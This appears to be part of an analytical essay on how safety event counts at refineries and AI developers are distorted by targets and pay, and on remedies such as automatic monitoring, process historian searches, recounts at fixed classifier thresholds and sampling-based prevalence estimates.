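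Preventing 50 lifts a year may take new control valves and weeks of lost production, whereas leaving 50 brief lifts out of a handwritten log costs nothing. If both would earn the same bonus, some of the reported improvement will probably come from lifts that weren't recorded.

Records made before anyone was judged by the figures are largely free of this problem. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method for monitoring deaths, later applied to the old data, would have identified him in 1988. They argue that if he had known about such monitoring, he would probably have kept the deaths below the level that raised an alarm. The computer history at Texas City was similarly useful to investigators because nobody's bonus depended on the stored liquid levels, so operators had no motive to alter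 them.

### The case for keeping the count

Hopkins warned that people will manage an indicator once it affects them, but he still wants process safety to count towards executives' pay. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* he argues that senior managers' incentives matter most because these managers have the most influence on safety. He would keep site-wide measures even in the contracts of executives who can do little about gas leaks, because the measures remind them of the company's goals. Executives can then set matching goals for the people below them, who can do the same for their own staff.

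The argument for keeping a safety measure in a pay scheme is strong, because dropping it leaves the rewards for low cost and high output in place. An accurate count also does not protect anyone unless someone acts on it. The ambulance services' experience supports this. They had the same eight-minute target for years, but performance jumped only when managers had something to lose.

Hopkins also thinks the best indicators are failures of safety controls in actual use, since each one brings the plant closer to an accident. The companies he studied used plant trips and alarm rates in this way. He overstates the case when he writes that better figures on such indicators "must enhance process safety". A drop in trips improves safety if it happens because the process runs more steadily, but not if it happens because somebody raised the set point.

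Hopkins's better answer to manipulation is to count events that are hard to hide. For offshore drilling, he recommends counting kicks, the inflows into a well that can lead to a blowout, because identifying one takes less judgement than estimating the weight of a gas release. The rig's instruments also record the data automatically, so a reviewer can check the crew's reports against the readings.

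When Hopkins wrote, regulators in Norway and Australia required companies to report every kick, but the United States did not. After the Macondo blowout, BP put kicks and similar well control events first on its new list of drilling indicators. Hopkins noted that it was unclear how BP would make the indicators matter, for instance whether they would enter anyone's performance agreement. The kick count has therefore been little tested under the pressure that damages other counts.

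Some wells are more likely to have kicks than others, so counting kicks makes a company that drills difficult wells look worse. Hopkins accepts this objection and suggests adjusting for difficulty with an index that sorts wells into five levels by features such as water depth and the amount of salt to drill through. The adjustment makes comparisons fairer, but it brings back a little room for judgement because somebody has to enter those features, although water depth at least is easy to check.

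He proposes a second indicator, the time a crew takes to notice a kick. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, already ran unannounced tests, perhaps weekly, in which they simulated a kick and timed the response. A crew could still get faster by practising for the simulation, but that is more or less what the company wants.

CCPS defends an imperfect count differently, by treating an early rise in near-miss reports as a sign of better reporting. This is sensible in the first year or two of a reporting programme, but a manager who reads every rise as better reporting and every fall as better safety will never get bad news from the count. The explanation should come with a prediction, such as that the total will level off once staff report most events. If the total keeps climbing after that, better reporting no longer explains the rise.

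Finally, a count can be useful even if it does not measure danger accurately. Bevan and Hood borrow a description of most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they prompt an inquiry rather than give a reading. If the same valve lifts three times in a month, an engineer should check the pressure control, even if the plant failed to record ten lifts elsewhere.

Hopkins makes a related distinction between a warning and a score. Before the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, nobody treated an unusually cold temperature there as the warning it should have been. A yearly count of such events would have been little use, because someone needed to ask why that one had happened. When the count is a target, people may leave out the events that would embarrass them most, so a log of 75 lifts out of 150 may be missing the ones most worth investigating.

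### How far "meaningless" is justified

Strathern wrote that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, which is a weaker claim than saying it becomes meaningless. The health targets fit her claim, since the official figures exaggerated an improvement that patients also noticed.

A count is nearly meaningless for some uses. A published total of blocked requests or banned accounts is a nearly worthless measure of how dangerous the users are if it comes without the number of users or the share of abuse caught. A small year-to-year change in valve lifts is just as poor a measure of danger if staff record the lifts by hand and their managers gain from a low number. In both cases, the share of events counted can easily change more than the danger does.

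When managers want a low count, a rise is more believable than a fall, unless the plant has just fitted new sensors or started a reporting programme. If an AI developer wants a high total of bans, a fall in that total is better evidence than a rise, though a looser threshold would also produce a fall.

Counts are most reliable when nobody has to decide whether to record an event. If the fall from 90 to 75 were in trips that the control system logged automatically, with the same sensors and set points in both years, it would be a real fall in trips. But two counts of that size typically differ by about 13 through chance alone, so a manager should wait another year or two before claiming credit.

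## Ways to keep a demand count informative

If a control system logs every trip automatically, nobody can leave one out because it seemed too brief or too embarrassing. This protects the detection and recording steps of a count, but people still decide what each event was and whether to publish it, so those later steps need other remedies.

### Monitors on relief valves

The Bay Area Air Quality Management District (BAAQMD) already required refineries to report every relief device release above 10 pounds, but did not require equipment that could detect one. From late 2001 to mid-2002, its staff audited the five Bay Area refineries and searched stored pressure, temperature and flow readings for signs of releases. Their report on the results is in BAAQMD's *Board of Directors' Regular Meeting* (2005), the papers for a board meeting that December.

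Operators often relied on hearing a valve open. Some pressure sensors were too far from the valve to show the pressure there. Others stored one-minute averages, which can hide a short lift. If the pressure jumps from 9 bar to 12 bar for six seconds, the average for that minute is only 9.3 bar. For some devices, the refineries did not keep readings long enough for anyone to check them later.

The auditors found two releases that refinery staff had missed. Both were under 10 pounds, so the refineries had not broken the reporting rule. The auditors found no definite case of a missed release above that limit, but too much data was missing to rule one out. BAAQMD warned in its *Public Workshop Notice* (August 2005) that many sites could not detect every reportable release or determine its size.

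Communities for a Better Environment argued that the refineries' reports understated emissions. The refineries believed they had detected most or all releases. BAAQMD's staff thought any missing ones were mostly small, because a large release is hard to overlook. Of the 43 releases reported between July 1998 and September 2005, only eight were under 100 pounds. Poor detection could explain the shortage of small releases, but relief valves can also discharge so fast that few releases stay small.

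Both sides agreed that the rule should require monitoring. The staff estimated that a pressure sensor would cost $1,000 to $1,500 per device. Fitting one to all 324 devices that vented to the air would therefore have cost less than $500,000, compared with about $192.5 million to send all their discharges to new flares.

The board adopted the monitoring requirement unanimously on 21 December 2005. Since June 2007, according to BAAQMD's *New Reporting and Demonstration Requirements for Regulation 8, Rule 28* (2007), each site has had to detect any release above 10 pounds, alert its operators, and determine the time, duration and amount. It must check the monitoring system at least once a day and explain to the district why its sensors are accurate enough and take readings often enough to catch a 10-pound release. The index of BAAQMD's *Regulation 8, Rule 28* (2021) still lists sections on the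 monitoring and the explanation.

A second release from the same "source" within five years can force a refinery to install controls, so the count depends on which releases are grouped together, and monitoring alone cannot settle that. The staff wanted the rule to apply to a whole process unit, while the refineries wanted to limit it to the equipment in one pressure system. BAAQMD's *Approved Minutes* (2005) record that the board left out the staff's definition and kept the word "source". The minutes also describe a duty to keep monitoring data for two years, so if inspectors suspect in the fourth year that a refinery missed an earlier release, the readings that could prove it may be gone.

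Nor can a monitor make a company report what it detects, which the district accused Valero of failing to do.

### Data that nobody can edit

The South Coast air district, which covers much of the Los Angeles area, also guarded against tampering with the data. Its *Rule 1173 Control of Volatile Organic Compound Leaks and Releases from Components* (2007) required refineries to fit "tamper-proof" electronic monitors to relief devices that vent process equipment to the air. The rule defines "tamper-proof" as encrypting all the collected data so that nobody can modify it. The monitors must record how long each release lasts and allow the refinery to calculate the amount released.

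Encryption prevents tampering with a reading only after the monitor has taken it, so it does not correct errors from a badly calibrated sensor. Converting the duration into a quantity also requires assumptions about the flow.

The 2007 rule was looser for chemical plants. A plant could comply by fitting tamper-proof monitors to only 20% of its devices. The rule did not specify which ones, so a manager who wanted a low count could choose the valves least likely to lift. Alternatively, the plant could rely on ordinary process instruments, with visual indicators where those would not work.

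### Searching stored readings

Most large plants keep a *process historian*, a database of instrument readings over time. Investigators searched one after the Texas City explosion, but a plant can search its own routinely.

When a relief valve lifts, the pressure often rises to the set point, levels off while the valve is open, and then falls. An engineer can search a year of pressure readings for this pattern and compare the results with the lift log. If the readings contain 40 such episodes and the log lists 15 lifts, staff recorded at most 38% of the lifts.

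Two incomplete records can also give an estimate of how many lifts are missing from both. Suppose the log has 30 lifts, the historian has 40, and 20 appear in both. The log therefore has half of the historian's lifts. If it also has half of all lifts, there were 60 in total. The two records together contain 50 different lifts, so about ten are missing from both. But large lifts are more likely to appear in both records, which makes the estimate too low.

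This comparison also checks the plant's design. Summers explains in *Measuring the Reliability of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks* that the international standard IEC 61511 requires owners to verify the demand rate on their safety instrumented systems. She suggests that they consider recording demands automatically, along with the process conditions at the time. *Use Process Historian Data to Understand and Assure Barriers*, a 2018 conference paper, describes a company that had started to use its historian in this way. An article in the chemical engineering publication *CEP Magazine* recommends the method for checking the assumptions of hazard studies.

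A process historian contains only what the instruments measured. A relief valve with no nearby sensor leaves no clear pattern in the data, and a search for pressures above the set point will miss a worn valve that opens below that pressure. The search also has to account for periods when staff had disconnected an instrument, because a gap in the data looks like a period without demands.

### Counting under two definitions

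A plant can protect how it classifies events as demands by keeping the definition of a demand fixed for several years and announcing any change in advance. When the definition does change, the plant can report totals under both versions for a while.

The plant described earlier, which stopped counting trips that only protect a machine, had 34 trips in year 3 under the old definition and 16 under the new one. If it publishes both figures, readers can see that the drop from 32 the year before to 16 came from the new definition.

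Using the overlap to convert earlier totals can give the wrong trend if the mix of trips has changed. In year 3 the new total was 47% of the old one. Applying that percentage to the 30 trips in year 1 gives 14, so the plant seems to have got worse, from 14 to 16. It actually had 20 trips under the new definition in year 1, so it had improved.

If the plant records the device and reason for each trip, it can recount every past year under the new definition instead of converting the old counts. It can't do this from totals alone. Likewise, when Anthropic listed more grounds for banning an account, it could have recounted its earlier bans, provided it had stored the reason for each one.

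When the definition of a demand stays fixed, people have time to learn which events fall just outside it. Staff can also gradually interpret the same words more loosely. A plant can test for looser interpretation by asking two engineers to classify the same 30 old events every year without seeing the earlier answers.

### Measures to publish beside the count

Most tricks that lower a trip count raise some other figure. A plant that tracks both is harder to misread.

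| What lowers the trip count | Figure that should rise |
|---|---|
| Someone leaves the trip in bypass | Hours in bypass |
| A manager calls a real trip an instrument fault | Spurious trips |
| An engineer raises the set point | Relief valve lifts |
| The trip fails to act when needed | Failures on demand |

The pairs are imperfect because a higher set point produces extra lifts only when the pressure climbs quickly, and a rise in spurious trips may mean the instruments are wearing out. A spurious trip can also be more serious than it looks. Summers gives the example of a system that detects a dangerous fault in one of its own devices and shuts the process down. Staff see an unnecessary shutdown, but the fault could have disabled the protection. She advises maintenance technicians to write down what they find and leave the classification to people who know the system's design. This also takes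 the decision away from the manager whose figures depend on it.

The number of failures on demand is the most useful figure to report alongside a demand count, but it is also the slowest to collect. Suppose a trip faces 12 demands a year and should fail no more than once in 23 demands. To be 95% sure that it meets this standard, a plant needs about 68 demands in a row without a failure, which would take nearly six years.

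Tests add evidence sooner if everyone grades them the same way. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's 2019 guide to relief devices, a valve passes if it opens within 3% of its set pressure and counts as "failed to danger" if it opens more than 10% above it. A valve too dirty to test as found also counts as failed to danger, so a plant gains nothing from a missing result. The guide treats a relief valve isolated by a closed valve the same way.

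Some companies combine these figures into one number. Goteti's *Process Safety Risk Index calculation based on Historian data* proposes an index for senior managers based on demands, time in bypass and whether staff tested components on time. A single index is convenient, but better testing can offset a rise in demands, and a manager judged by the index would look for the easiest way to improve it. The short-term version also assumes that every safety system fails as often as its designers calculated, so it would not reveal a trip that fails more often. Managers should see the separate figures as well.

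### Keeping Tier 3 counts away from pay

These checks make a false count easier to spot, but people would still want a low count. A company can weaken that motive by using Tier 3 counts only for its own learning and leaving them out of bonuses and public rankings. This helps most with events that a person has to report, such as a brief lift of a valve that has no sensor.

Hopkins would object that people ignore an indicator with no consequences. A company could instead reward the quality of the record. If the historian recorded 40 lifts and staff logged 15 of them, the manager's goal could be to raise that share from 38% to 90%. The manager would then benefit when staff reported more lifts. Staff might write useless one-line reports to reach the goal, so someone would have to read a sample of them.

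The more serious objection to a private count is that outsiders can't see it. A refinery's neighbours have reason to distrust it, since managers at Texas City left bad news out of reports to their own superiors. One compromise is to give the full record to a regulator or an independent auditor, who would tell the public whether it was complete without publishing a ranking. BAAQMD's rule is similar in that a refinery reports releases above 10 pounds and must let the district see the monitoring data behind them. But neighbours would still have to trust the auditor to act if the record was complete and alarming.

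### Recounting AI traffic at one threshold

If an AI developer keeps its classifier's scores, it can undo the effect of a changed threshold by recounting requests at the old one. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in January and blocks the 50,000 that score above 0.6. By July it has raised the threshold to 0.8 and blocks 8,000 of 14 million requests, so the published total has dropped by 84%.

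The company can use the July scores to count how many requests would have passed the old threshold. If the count is 56,000, suspicious requests rose by 12%, but their rate fell by 20%, from 5,000 to 4,000 per million requests. Outsiders could reach the same conclusion if the company published the recount and the total number of requests.

Storage would cost very little, since 10 million scores at 50 bytes each take up half a gigabyte. Privacy is a greater concern, because a score linked to an account may reveal that someone asked about a sensitive subject. The company can avoid this by storing only the daily number of requests in each score band, such as 0.60 to 0.65. It could then recount demands with the threshold set at the edge of any band, but it could not look again at a particular request or tell whether one person had sent many.

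The recount works only while the classifier stays the same. A retrained classifier may give the same request a different score, so the company would have to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as with a changed definition, which uses extra computing power. The company could also run the new version on old conversations, but only if it had kept their text.

A stricter threshold also adds to the traffic being scored, because more people will rephrase blocked requests and try again. A recount can't include requests that were never scored, such as the contractor traffic that skipped Anthropic's biological filter.

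### Measured errors and fixed test requests

A developer that knows its classifier's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can rearrange the earlier formula for blocked requests to estimate the base rate:

share harmful = (share blocked − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The developer can estimate the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) by running a fixed set of harmful test requests every month. If the classifier blocks 900 of 1,000 in one month and 800 in the next, it has become less sensitive, regardless of how the total number of blocks changed. The developer can estimate the false positive rate (FPR) the same way with harmless requests, but a sample of real traffic that reviewers have judged harmless is better because it reflects what users ask.

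The formula works well when harm is common. Take a service with 10 million requests, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%. If 1% of requests are scams, the service blocks 139,500. If the developer mismeasures the FPR as 0.49%, it will estimate about 101,100 scam requests instead of 100,000, which is close enough.

If only 100 of the 10 million requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, the same small error in the FPR leads to an estimate of about 1,220, which is about 12 times the true number. Developers are unlikely to know their FPR precisely enough to use this method for rare dangers, such as attempts to build a biological weapon.

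Test requests also become less informative over time. Engineers may tune the classifier until it catches those particular requests, so the score improves while real attackers still get through. Keeping the requests secret from the team that trains the classifier delays this. Eventually the developer has to replace the set, and it should run the old and new sets together for a few months so readers can see how much of any change in the score comes from the new requests.

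### Estimating harm from random samples

Social media companies faced a similar problem with totals of removed posts, which rise when moderators work harder. Meta therefore publishes *prevalence*, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. YouTube's equivalent is the *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. Both companies sample views and have reviewers judge the content. The estimates include material that the filters missed, so a company cannot improve them by removing more harmless posts.

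An AI developer could sample its answered requests in the same way. If 1% of them are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 100 harmful ones, and the estimated share will probably fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. Reviewing the sample at 30 seconds per request would take about 83 hours.

When harms are rare, reviewing enough requests to count them takes too long. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read a million to find about ten, which would take more than 8,000 hours. The developer can save time by reading a larger share of the high-scoring requests and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose there are 100 harmful requests and 95 of them are among the 100,000 with the highest scores. Reviewers who read a random 20,000 of those 100,000 would find about 19 harmful requests in 167 hours.

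This leaves the 9.9 million low-scoring requests, where the classifier's worst mistakes are. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or almost 3,000 requests. Sampling can therefore show that a lot of abuse is getting through, but not that almost none is. A developer can have another AI model read far more, as Anthropic did with its contractors' conversations, but then the estimate depends on that model's accuracy.

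Sampling also means that employees read strangers' conversations. Removing names helps, but people often describe their lives in enough detail to identify themselves. Some business customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their requests, so the sample would leave those requests out. If abusers moved to those accounts, the estimate would fall while the danger stayed the same. Developers should at least publish the share of traffic that their samples cover.

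### Disclosure laws

Existing law does little to require such figures. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties correspond roughly to Tiers 1 and 2 of the refinery standard. Neither the law nor the code requires a developer to publish how many requests it blocked, how many of those were harmless, or how much traffic it screened.

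The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring online services that moderate content to report on their automated tools, including indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate. But Anthropic's report under the act is too narrow to supply the missing figures for the company's total of banned accounts.

An outside evaluator could check much of this without reading many conversations. The evaluator could use the daily score bands to recount blocks at a fixed threshold, and run a private set of test requests to measure the classifier's sensitivity. The evaluator would also need a list of all traffic that bypasses the classifier.
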